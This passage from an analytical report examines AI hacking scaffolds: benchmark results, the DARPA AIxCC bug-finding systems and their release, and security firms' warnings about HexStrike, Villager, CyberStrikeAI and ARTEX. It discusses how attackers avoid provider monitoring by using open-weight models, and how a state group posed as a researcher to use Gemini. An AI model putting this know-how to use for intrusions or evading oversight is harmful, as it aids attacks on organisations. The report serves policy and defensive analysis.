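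Their comparison of general agents gets less attention but is just as relevant to whether tools should be published. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, while two open-source coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, averaged 55.5 and 52. Codex's lead over both is larger than the gap between Codex and MAPTA. So scaffolds did matter with GPT-5, but the most useful one was made by a company selling a programming assistant. Security-specific instructions lowered Codex's average from 70 challenges to 61 with one version and 64 with another. That makes an 800-word hacking prompt like the one Kang's group withheld in 2024 look less valuable now, though that prompt was written for a much weaker model.

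A very small scaffold can also perform well. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a 630-line hacking scaffold, about a fifteenth the size of CAI's core code. Its planner keeps track of the long-term plan and hands each task to a fresh executor, which reports back and is then discarded. Happe and Cito tested it on a simulated company network that many researchers use, starting from a machine already inside. With either Claude Opus 4.7 or the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, it took over all three sections of the network in three of five runs. In early tests, a still simpler coding agent got the first foothold but no further, so the planner may be necessary.

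Happe and Cito of TU Wien ask whether purpose-built hacking scaffolds are a temporary fix for weak models, and they expect scaffolds to shrink as models improve. They used the same reasoning to justify publishing Cochise, arguing that so little code adds little ability and that any danger comes from the model. They also argue that criminals usually take ready-made tools instead of building their own, but this argument is weaker because Cochise is now a ready-made tool.

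Researchers who study programming agents have far more data on scaffolds, and they disagree about how much scaffolds matter. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three open-weight models attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These percentages understate the practical effects. If about half the runs succeeded, a model's success rate would typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and a scaffold's by about 3. The scaffold affected cost more than success, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

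By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which calls the scaffold a harness, cites tests on another set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in a scaffold made for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. These gaps are larger than those in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* mainly because the three scaffolds compared there all suit programming, whereas the general-purpose one suits it badly. Part of ARTEMIS's lead in its hacking trial likewise reflects a weak baseline, because several of its rivals gave up early, refused or stalled.

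Studies that follow scaffolds across generations of models mostly find that the gap in scores between scaffolds narrows. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a standard programming test depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. It also finds that more complex scaffolds aren't reliably better.

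*Beyond the Model* (2026) found that very weak models also gain little from a fuller scaffold. The fuller scaffold barely helped DeepSeek's R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 with it and 33.7 with a minimal one. This is probably because weak models can't use the extra features and strong ones don't need them.

This matters for release because attackers who want to avoid a developer's monitoring have to use open-weight models. Happe and Cito point out that scaffolds still help smaller models on attacks across several machines. A published framework would then add most for attackers who run middling models on their own hardware, where nobody else can cut them off. Researchers have not yet properly tested whether hacking follows the same pattern as programming, but if it does, this advantage should fade as better open-weight models appear.

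Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested an older PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that ran on ordinary university hardware. A person ran its commands but made no decisions. On the two harder of three practice machines, it completed about half the steps but never finished the break-in. A newer, autonomous PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 broke into all three. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, Lovelace and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to either one. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted some early runs with Claude until the team got approval through its programme for security researchers. Nobody could have interrupted the runs with Kimi.

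Lovelace and colleagues also gave both versions an extra memory of what the agent had already explored, since many developers blame failures on forgetting. The memory improved neither version's results and nearly tripled the older one's thinking time. In the failed runs they reviewed, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but did not turn it into a plan of attack.

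## The bug-finding systems open-sourced after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Researchers built the scaffolds in those experiments to break into machines. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) instead searches a program's source code for flaws, proves that they are real and often writes patches for them. Seven of the most capable CRSs are public because DARPA, the US military's research agency, required the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their code.

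### The competition

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. DARPA wanted software that could find and patch flaws, without human help, in the open-source code that hospitals, power plants and water systems rely on. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal, and the top seven each won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The top three prizes in the final were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

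An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, introduced the idea of a CRS. According to *SoK*, a systematic analysis of AIxCC by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), the earlier systems wrote exploits against their opponents' programs while patching their own, and all the programs were custom-made for the contest. In AIxCC, each system worked alone on real software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and teams earned no points for attacks.

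In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours, and their makers could not intervene. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, writing most of them by hand so that models could not recall them from training data. Tasks covering a project's whole codebase lasted 12 hours, and those covering one recent change lasted six.

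A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch that fixed it. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Correctly linking the two earned up to 4 more points, for a maximum of 12. Systems could also earn a little by judging whether bug reports from other tools were genuine. Mistakes lowered a task's score through a multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. A system with 90% correct submissions lost almost nothing, while one with 40% lost 13%.

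A month before announcing the results, DARPA (2025) confirmed that the finalists would release their systems under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Such licences must let anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose. Four of the seven finalists published their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA named the winners, and the other three did so later. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* also offers the challenges, the scoring software and other tools from the competition.

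### From source code to a tested patch

The finalists' systems accepted projects in the format used by OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. The format includes a script that builds the program and at least one fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds raw data into a chosen part of the software, such as its image reader. Fuzzing harnesses are different from the evaluation harnesses that run and score agents.

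The CRS builds the program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program as soon as it does something unsafe, such as reading outside its own memory. It then fuzzes the program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer usually alters earlier inputs at random and keeps any that reach new code. This is fast, but random changes rarely produce an input with a valid checksum or compressed section.

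Language models help because they can read the code and work out what input it expects. The finalists mostly used them to write short scripts that generate such inputs. Most systems also had models list suspicious places in the code and try to trigger a crash at each one. Inputs that fail to cause a crash can still give the fuzzer better starting points, and the fuzzer's records can show the model which code has not yet been reached.

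*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen et al., 2026), which presents a later version of one finalist's system, describes a planted flaw that random fuzzing would miss. The flaw appeared only when a message contained a leap second, and the program rejected most leap seconds as invalid dates. The agent checked which code each attempt had reached and tried historical leap seconds until one was accepted, which took 127 rounds.

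An input that causes a crash is the system's proof of vulnerability. The CRS reruns it to check that the crash is repeatable and discards inputs that trigger a flaw it has already found. Patching agents then study the crash report and the surrounding code, write a fix and rebuild the program. If the input still causes a crash, or the project's own tests fail, they revise the fix and try again.

Buttercup, from Trail of Bits, follows these steps closely. The company's *Buttercup is now open-source!* describes four parts: a coordinator, a fuzzing engine with a model that suggests inputs, a set of program analysis tools that find relevant code for the models, and a patching system with seven agents. Trail of Bits broke the work into fixed steps, used models only where conventional tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models.

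Atlantis, built by researchers at Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, runs many bug-finding and patching methods side by side. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one bug-finding subsystem for C, one for Java and one for both. Each combines fuzzers with language models, and the three share promising inputs. Eight patching agents of different designs, two of them off-the-shelf coding agents, work on each flaw until one produces a valid patch. The team planned for about 1,500 processor cores on each task covering a whole codebase and 3,000 on each task covering a recent change. The surviving logs record 1,003 crashing inputs, 118 of which passed the organisers' checks, and 47 patches, 41 of which passed.

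### Results and what decided them

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws, so early coverage such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives 77% and 61% for the final.

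The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java. They patched 11, all in Java. Later counts of these flaws are higher, probably because people kept confirming candidates after the ceremony. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste counts 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which oversaw the reporting of these flaws.

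DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits (2025) lists spending that totals about $355,000 for the seven teams. That is about $1,000 per team for each of the 48 scored challenges, so DARPA must have counted tasks differently.

| Team and system | Score | Flaws found | Correct submissions | Spending | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 91% | $103,300 | Failed on one Java project |
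| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 89% | $39,600 | Stopped after the third of seven phases |
| Theori, RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 44% | $31,800 | Stopped after the fourth phase and lost 16 points for errors |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 54% | $75,400 | Lost 14 points for errors |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 95% | $57,800 | Had 53 components and proved unreliable |
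| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 89% | $39,800 | Had a bug in the code that submitted patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 43% | $7,800 | Crashed after making 1,200 inputs for one flaw |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. Atlantis built most of its lead in the later phases, after its closest rivals had stopped working. BugBuster found nearly as many flaws as Atlantis but scored about a quarter as much because of its submission bug. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which bug-finding method works best. Several of the paper's authors competed, including members of Team Atlanta, but they had the organisers' records and let the other teams review the passages about them.

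Zhang and colleagues also tested how well simple methods worked. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java). Given the crashing inputs, Claude Code with a model from early 2025 wrote correct patches for 33 flaws. They estimate that a system that did nothing but apply such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues mostly credit the language models. FuzzingBrain found several of those flaws with little besides ordinary fuzzing and models, which supports this explanation. The 22 flaws, about a third of the total, roughly measure how much the systems add for anyone who could already run a fuzzer, including an attacker. The true benefit may be larger, because the researchers pointed their fuzzer at the entry points that led to flaws, while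 the finalists had to search up to 55 entry points per project.

### The case for publishing and the gap between a crash and a break-in

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that finding and patching flaws is slow and expensive and depends on too few experts, while attackers already use AI. He said that releasing the new systems gave defenders immediate access to them. CyberScoop reports that Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, told a media briefing he hoped developers would build the systems into their work to catch flaws before releasing software. He also expected outsiders to improve the code.

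Neither of them addressed attackers using the systems, but Zhang and colleagues do in their ethics statement. They accept that explaining these designs could help someone build malicious tools. They argue that a CRS repairs flaws as well as finding them, and that defenders gain if they can find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. But an attacker can turn off the patching and use only the bug-finding. The benefit to defenders depends on somebody running the system for them, the project accepting the patch and software owners installing it.

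A better argument for release is that a CRS does only the first part of an attacker's work. It produces an input that crashes a test build, and many crashes only stop the program. To break in, an attacker has to turn the crash into control over what the program does, usually despite operating system and compiler defences. The attacker must also find an organisation running the vulnerable version and get the input to it. The real product may never pass outside data to the function that the test entry point calls. Once inside, the intruder has to keep access, spread through the network and take something. An agentic offensive framework such as ARTEX attempts the whole intrusion, while a CRS has no parts for scanning networks or controlling other people's machines.

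The agents in ExploitGym started roughly where a CRS stops, with an input that triggers a flaw. Even the best model turned fewer than a fifth of these inputs into working exploits, and most of the models' exploits failed against the targets' standard defences. The tests used models from spring 2026, and newer ones will do better.

Woeste writes that engineers reproduced all 27 real flaws from the competition, but some weren't security problems because they fell outside what the projects treat as a threat. The Java library Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document. Only two of the 29 previously unknown flaws that Sheng and colleagues reported with FuzzingBrain V2 received a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That is weaker evidence that the others weren't security problems, since developers often fix flaws without asking for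 a number.

For some kinds of flaw, the gap between proof and exploit is narrower. The planted flaws included command injection, in which a program runs an instruction hidden in its input. An input that proves such a flaw is already close to an exploit.

The systems also need source code, so attackers can't use them directly on closed-source products. But many commercial products contain open-source components, and OSS-Fuzz already supplies entry points for more than 1,000 projects. Other projects need an entry point first, and SHERPA, a tool in the competition's archive, writes them automatically.

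A private list of unpatched flaws in popular software is valuable to an attacker even if it includes no exploits. The attacker can skip the search for flaws, which is often the longest part of developing a zero-day attack, and has no reason to follow researchers' disclosure customs. Because the attacker needs only one flaw that works, defenders have to get every serious flaw on the list fixed.

The competition's rules, not a technical limit, kept exploit-writing out of the finalists' cyber reasoning systems. Someone with a capable enough model could connect an exploit-writing agent to one of the published systems, which would take engineering work but no new method. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automated pipeline that finds flaws, assesses whether attackers could exploit them and writes patches. One run on the Linux kernel validated 948 flaws that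 would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The model calls cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI used its own cyber model and hasn't shown that an outsider could match the result.

### What happened to the systems after release

For months, most of the systems barely ran. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven and found them largely unusable outside their original teams. Each team had built its platform around the competition's cloud, which the organisers then shut down. Each system's parts were also so entangled that nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agents. Atlantis also needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage.

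Trail of Bits published a version of Buttercup for an ordinary laptop with 8 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory along with the competition code, so "largely unusable" is too strong a description of that system. Chin and colleagues themselves note that two other teams released standalone versions and a fourth wrote instructions for running its system locally.

Chin and colleagues' framework, OSS-CRS, runs different systems on one machine, limits their spending and lets them share results. They adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finding subsystems to it, which took about one working day for the Java subsystem, three for the one that handles both Java and C, and more than four for the C one. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects, with up to 24 hours and a $50 model budget for each, and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When they wrote the paper, maintainers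 had fixed three of the 10, confirmed one and not yet responded on the other six.

The dependence on a cloud that no longer existed therefore did little to prevent misuse. Chin and several colleagues had helped build Atlantis, so an outsider would have needed longer, but probably weeks rather than years. OSS-CRS is also public, so nobody has to repeat the work.

The systems send requests to commercial models such as Claude and GPT, so the providers could in principle detect attackers. But a request to find flaws in an open-source library looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the library's developers. OSS-CRS can also send requests to a model on the user's hardware, where no provider sees them. It is unclear how well the systems work with open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists barely explored them because the competition gave little reason to.

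FuzzingBrain came fourth in the competition. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found 28 flaws there, six of them real rather than planted, and patched 14. Zhang and colleagues report that AI wrote over 90% of its code. That suggests an attacker could build something similar without waiting for a release, although the FuzzingBrain team also had expert members and $2 million.

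The rebuilt FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the competition's 40 planted C flaws for about $1,800. Atlantis found 29 in the final, and Claude Code found 26. The comparison with Atlantis favors V2, because Sheng and colleagues gave V2 the right entry point for each flaw and a newer model than the finalists had used, and it did not have to keep a whole competition system running for six days. The comparison with Claude Code, which found 10 fewer flaws than V2, is fairer because that agent had a similarly recent model, the same entry points and up to two hours of human guidance per flaw.

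Much of V2's advantage came from tools that show the agents which code an input reaches. Without these tools, V2 found 28 flaws instead of 36, and one of the 12 hardest instead of nine. The scaffold mattered more here than in most of the hacking experiments, perhaps because finding a crash deep inside a program depends on detailed feedback from running it.

By the time Woeste wrote her account, FuzzingBrain had found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including PHP and the widely used caching program memcached, and maintainers had fixed nine of those flaws. The makers of BugBuster had found 12 flaws in and around the Linux kernel and 10 in other software. These findings help defenders, but 42 of the 87 flaws from the first two systems still had no fix. An attacker running the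 same software on the same projects might have found many of them.

*FuzzingBrain* has also become a source of tests for models. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) collects 77 verified flaws from 43 projects, each paired with a version of the code that contains it. Like ExploitGym, it helps attackers wherever a flaw is unfixed or owners haven't updated their software.

### The burden on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of the software that these systems examine, and they have to check every report. Chin and colleagues describe two disputes over reports from AI tools in general. The curl project closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video and audio tool, criticised Google for sending valid bug reports without patches. A CRS should help with both problems because it proves each flaw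 with a crash and can suggest a fix.

The systems' proofs that a bug exists are more dependable than their patches. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check. Zhang and colleagues saw similar errors. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed the program's behavior in ways its tests didn't cover. A maintainer who trusts such a patch may think a flaw is gone when attackers can still reach it by another route.

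The organisers therefore have people check findings before they reach maintainers. The security firm Ada Logics reproduced each real flaw from the competition before reporting it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, has set up a working group on cyber reasoning systems (CRSs) and now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain. It plans to check findings and patches before they reach projects. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), the group had brought all the finalists' CRSs into OSS-CRS by April but still needed a way to sort findings before using it widely. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, Trail of Bits staff also review findings first, according to Moon's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (2026).

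This checking takes skilled people's time, and attackers can skip most of it. They don't need to write patches, show that a crash meets a project's definition of a security bug, or avoid sending maintainers false alarms. The published systems therefore save attackers a larger share of their work at this stage than they save defenders, even though both get the same list of crashes.

### No documented misuse

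No public report appears to describe an attacker using Atlantis, Buttercup or any of the other finalists' systems, but this is weak evidence that nobody has. Litvak could trace testers' tools because attackers had built the code into malware, which security firms collect. A CRS runs on the attacker's computer and leaves nothing on the victim's. If someone used one to find a zero-day, investigators would see the exploit but not how its author found the flaw.

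Attackers also have alternatives that suit them better, such as general agents. At a July 2026 meeting of the working group, a participant who had hunted for bugs with and without OSS-CRS compared the two approaches. Security researchers tend to look for one kind of flaw across many projects, and a general agent can do that by checking out one project after another. According to OpenSSF's notes, OSS-CRS by comparison lacked knowledge that carries over between projects, campaigns that users can pause and resume, and automatic selection of targets. An attacker looking for any usable flaw in any popular program would value all three.

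## HexStrike AI, Villager and CyberStrikeAI: early warnings and what came of them

A CRS only finds and patches flaws. In 2025 programmers also released free frameworks that let a model attempt a whole intrusion, and security firms soon warned that attackers would adopt them or already had. They warned about HexStrike AI and Villager in September 2025, before anyone had publicly tied either to a break-in. They warned about CyberStrikeAI in early 2026, after investigators found it on a server that an attacker had used against organisations around the world.

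### HexStrike AI and the ten-minute claim

The security researcher Muhammad Osama released HexStrike AI in 2025 as a free tool for red teams and bug bounty hunters. It consists mostly of integrations with more than 150 security programs, which let a model start each one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. The user supplies the model, such as Claude or GPT. The model chooses a program, and HexStrike runs it, returns the output and tries again if the command fails. Attackers could already get scanners and similar programs separately, so HexStrike's main addition was the connection to a model.

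In early September a warning from the security company Check Point, *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (Check Point Research, 2025), described HexStrike as a "brain" that could direct more than 150 specialised AI agents. According to Check Point's own analysis of the code, however, these "agents" were the 150 programs that HexStrike wraps.

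The warning was more alarming because attackers were already exploiting one of three flaws that the software company Citrix had disclosed in NetScaler on 26 August. Companies use NetScaler devices to manage network traffic and remote logins. Check Point based its claims about HexStrike and these flaws on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attackers wanted to use HexStrike against the new flaws | Forum posts that Check Point saw in the 12 hours after Citrix's announcement |
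| HexStrike worked against them | One Russian-language post whose writer claimed success |
| It cut the time needed for an exploit from days to under ten minutes | The attackers' own statements |
| Attackers were planting web shells, hidden pages that give remote control of a server | Compromised devices, with nothing to show that HexStrike was involved |
| Attackers were selling lists of vulnerable devices found with HexStrike | Posts offering such lists, though finding a device takes only a scan |

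The web shells are the weakest part of the evidence. Attackers had begun exploiting the Citrix flaw before the company announced it, so at least some of the break-ins came before the forum discussion. People who sell access to hacked networks also have reason to exaggerate what they can do. Check Point had the source code and could have measured how long HexStrike took to break into an unpatched device in a laboratory, but its warning describes no such test.

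The ten-minute figure was treated as more certain as others repeated it. In its warning, Check Point first attributed the figure to attackers, then wrote that a task that used to take days or weeks could be "initiated" in under ten minutes, without saying how long it would take to finish. A later news summary by Check Point Research (2025) listed the cut "from days to minutes" as a feature of the tool. On 5 September, Thailand's national response team still credited the figure to attackers in *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (ThaiCERT, 2025), but it also treated forum talk from days earlier as proof, calling HexStrike "concrete evidence" that offensive AI was already a real weapon.

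Check Point sells security products and used the warning to recommend AI-driven defences. Its most urgent advice, to install Citrix's fixes, was sound whether or not HexStrike worked.

Better evidence about HexStrike came from Google, which could see what some attackers typed into its Gemini models. Its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that APT31, a Chinese state hacking group, had tried out HexStrike in late 2025. The group posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse the results of tests against specific targets in the United States. Google disabled the group's accounts and reported no break-ins. It wrote that AI had not yet given any state group abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

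By May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group had found that a suspected Chinese group had used HexStrike against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group combined HexStrike with software that kept a running record of what the agent had learned about the target. It also used Strix, a framework in which several agents test for flaws, to check which weaknesses were real. The programs that Google names do reconnaissance, and Google does not report whether the group broke into either target.

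### Villager and its 10,030 downloads

Villager came from Cyberspike, a Chinese group that presents it as a tool for penetration tests. Regalado and Rousseau (2025) describe its parts in *Cyberspike Villager*. They work for Straiker, which sells security for AI systems. Villager is a fuller scaffold than HexStrike because it plans as well as connecting tools. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and a DeepSeek model splits it into subtasks, runs independent ones at the same time and makes a new plan when one fails. It draws on a library of 4,201 prompts. For the attacks, Villager starts temporary copies of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools, and deletes them and their logs after 24 hours.

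On 23 July 2025, Cyberspike put Villager on the Python Package Index, a public library of Python software. Regalado and Rousseau published their warning on 11 September, when it had 10,030 downloads, and called Villager the "AI-native successor" to Cobalt Strike. They reasoned that criminals had adopted Cobalt Strike and that Villager was easier to get and automated more of the work.

A download count includes repeat downloads by the same user and downloads by automated services that copy or scan the whole library. Straiker's own figures suggest that such downloads inflated the total. Over the 50 days from release to warning, the total averages about 200 downloads a day, but during the investigation Regalado and Rousseau saw only a little over 200 every three days. At that pace the total would have been about 3,400, so most of the downloads must have come in earlier bursts. Automated services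 could have produced these bursts by fetching each new version as it appeared, but so could a rush of curious users. Even an exact count of users would not separate attackers from testers, students and security analysts, including Straiker's.

The warning's evidence of attacks comes from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file to have many antivirus programs check it. Regalado and Rousseau write that finding the framework there "confirms" that attackers had already deployed such tools. An upload shows only that somebody had the file, and defenders also upload suspicious files. The upload that Regalado and Rousseau trace in detail is also of a different product, an older Cyberspike program from December 2023. Their two examples of Villager attacks are hypothetical.

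The older program is still the best reason in the report to distrust Cyberspike. Regalado and Rousseau found that it repackaged AsyncRAT, a remote-control program that criminals have used since its release in 2019. It could record keystrokes, take over webcams and hijack accounts on the chat service Discord. A tester with a client's permission seldom needs the last two. Regalado and Rousseau also found no website or other trace of a business behind the Cyberspike name. These findings are evidence about the maker's intentions, however many people downloaded Villager.

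The comparison with Cobalt Strike was therefore a forecast. Straiker acknowledged this in the body of its report, which refers to a "realistic risk", but not in the title. When security firms described Cobalt Strike as an attackers' tool, they could point to named gangs, victims and more than a thousand control servers, but Straiker had none of these for Villager.

Straiker's first recommendation was to install a gateway that inspects MCP traffic. That would do little against Villager, because its MCP messages pass between programs on the attacker's own machines, and only the resulting scans and break-in attempts reach the victim's network. A gateway helps with the separate problem of controlling the AI tools a company's own staff use.

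### CyberStrikeAI and the firewall campaign

A Chinese developer known as Ed1s0nZ published the first version of CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on 8 November 2025 and described it as a security testing platform. It connects a model to more than 100 security tools and includes an engine that coordinates them, preset roles for different kinds of tests, and a dashboard. It drew little notice until Amazon investigated a series of break-ins that turned out to involve it.

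AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is the first-hand report of those break-ins. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon judged the attacker to be a Russian-speaking individual or small group who wanted money and had limited skill. The attacker got in by trying common passwords on a huge scale against login pages that owners had left open to the internet with only weak passwords, and exploited no flaw in the firewalls. The attacker then used passwords stored in the firewalls to enter some of the networks behind them. In several organisations the attacker copied the full database of login secrets and went after backup servers, which often comes before ransomware.

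Amazon knew all this in unusual detail because the attacker had left working files on an open server, including victims' data, AI-written attack plans and the source code of custom tools. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software and plan each step, and combined the results with free programs such as Mimikatz. The files also recorded many failures. When a target was patched or had closed its ports, the attacker could not fix a broken exploit or invent another approach, and moved on. Some of the plans cited academic research on AI hacking agents. Amazon took this as a sign that the attacker followed the literature, but a model wrote the plans and may have supplied the references.

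The link to CyberStrikeAI comes from Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*; Amazon's report never mentions the tool. Team Cymru, which sells data on internet traffic, looked up a server address that Amazon had published and found that the server's responses to internet scans had identified it as running CyberStrikeAI. Traffic records showed the same address contacting FortiGate devices.

This shows that the attacker's server ran CyberStrikeAI, but traffic records can't show which program on a machine was responsible for its communications. The documented overlap also covers at most 11 days of the 39-day campaign, because Team Cymru began observing CyberStrikeAI servers on 20 January and last saw the tool at this address on 30 January. The tool may have run at other times without showing up in scans. The Hacker News (2026) nonetheless reported that the attacker had deployed CyberStrikeAI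 in the campaign, which goes further than either first-hand account.

According to Assured (2026), a British trade publication, other researchers found that the same attacker was also using HexStrike in December 2025 and had replaced it within eight weeks with ARXON, a custom system. ARXON sent data from victims' networks to Claude and DeepSeek and got back attack plans. HexStrike gave an attacker of modest skill a working start, but the attacker then built a substitute with ordinary AI services. Much of the damage came from guessing passwords, which doesn't require an agent.

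Team Cymru counted 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Only one of the 21 was the server from Amazon's report, and authorised testers may have run many of the others. Team Cymru predicted that use would accelerate and that Chinese state hackers would probably adopt the tool. It based the second prediction on the developer's contacts. Ed1s0nZ had shared CyberStrikeAI with a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence and the military, and had listed and later removed an award from a vulnerability database overseen by China's Ministry of State Security. These contacts make state interest plausible, but the only attacker who had been identified using the tool spoke Russian and was after money.

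The next official warning came from India on 4 November 2026, when CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, updated an earlier alert about unauthorised transfers from bank accounts. Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud* reports that the update named CyberStrikeAI and three other free tools, ARTEX, PentAGI and Cairn, among those used by a group CERT-In calls Crafty Falcon. CERT-In had analysed incidents reported by the victims, some of whom the attackers hit again after incomplete repairs. This was much stronger evidence of misuse than a forum post, but CERT-In listed the tools together, so it is unclear how much of the harm involved CyberStrikeAI. Mint's *CERT-In flags China-Linked AI cyberattacks on Indian banks* links the attacks to China in its headline, but the article says CERT-In had not identified the attackers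 or called them state-sponsored.

By then CyberStrikeAI belonged to ThreatBook, a security company based in Singapore and Hong Kong, which had bought it in September 2026 and kept the free version going alongside a closed edition for vetted companies. On 26 November ThreatBook withdrew the free version from GitHub and similar sites. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company cited attackers' growing use of such frameworks, including its own. It also warned users about forks that might appear elsewhere, implicitly conceding that it could not recall the code. More than 7,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project over the previous year. The withdrawal also left ThreatBook as the only official supplier of a product it sells, though its stated reason may still be true.

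### How the warnings turned out

Check Point was right that attackers would take up HexStrike. Public proof of the Chinese group's trial came about five months later, and proof of its use against companies in East Asia came after about eight. No public test yet supports the ten-minute claim. Straiker's forecast for Villager has less evidence behind it, since CERT-In's list of four tools, published 14 months after the warning, does not include Villager. Attackers may have used it quietly, especially as it deletes its own traces, but nothing so far supports the comparison with Cobalt Strike.

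Team Cymru's prediction of growth came true within nine months. In late November, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, found roughly 250 servers running CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru had found 21, though the two organizations may have counted differently. Team Cymru's prediction about Chinese state hackers remains unconfirmed.

Amazon's and Team Cymru's claims held up better than Check Point's and Straiker's because they connected a tool or a technique to particular victims, Amazon through the attacker's own files and Team Cymru through server and traffic records. Commercial interest does not explain the difference, since Amazon and Team Cymru also sell security services, and Amazon's report recommends several of its own. A reader in September 2025 could have asked Check Point and Straiker for similar evidence, such as one victim whose logs matched the tool or one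 attacker's server with the tool installed, but neither company had it.

Such evidence is available only after the damage, and the only good evidence available before the first victim is a trial of the tool itself. For HexStrike, that would have meant giving a novice and an expert the same unpatched devices, with and without the framework, and timing their attacks. The trial would also have measured marginal uplift, which cannot be measured from forum posts or downloads. It would not have predicted whether criminals would use the tool, and it would have needed repeating as models improved.

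The response was also slow when the evidence came late. Team Cymru completed its assessment of CyberStrikeAI on 26 February 2026, and the free version stayed up for exactly nine more months, even through a change of owner.

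## ARTEX: from testing tool to widespread attack tool

ARTEX was freely available for 74 days before its owner withdrew it, compared with just over a year for CyberStrikeAI. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as a free framework for penetration tests, and attackers were using it within weeks. By the time Autumn-27 withdrew it in October, GitHub users had forked it more than 12,000 times, as Help Net Security reports. Soon afterwards, a Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations.

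| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July | Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on GitHub |
| August | Attackers begin using it to find and exploit leaked passwords and keys |
| 27 September to 1 October | An attacker using ARTEX breaks into South Korean financial firms |
| 7 October | CrowdStrike reports on the Korean attacks |
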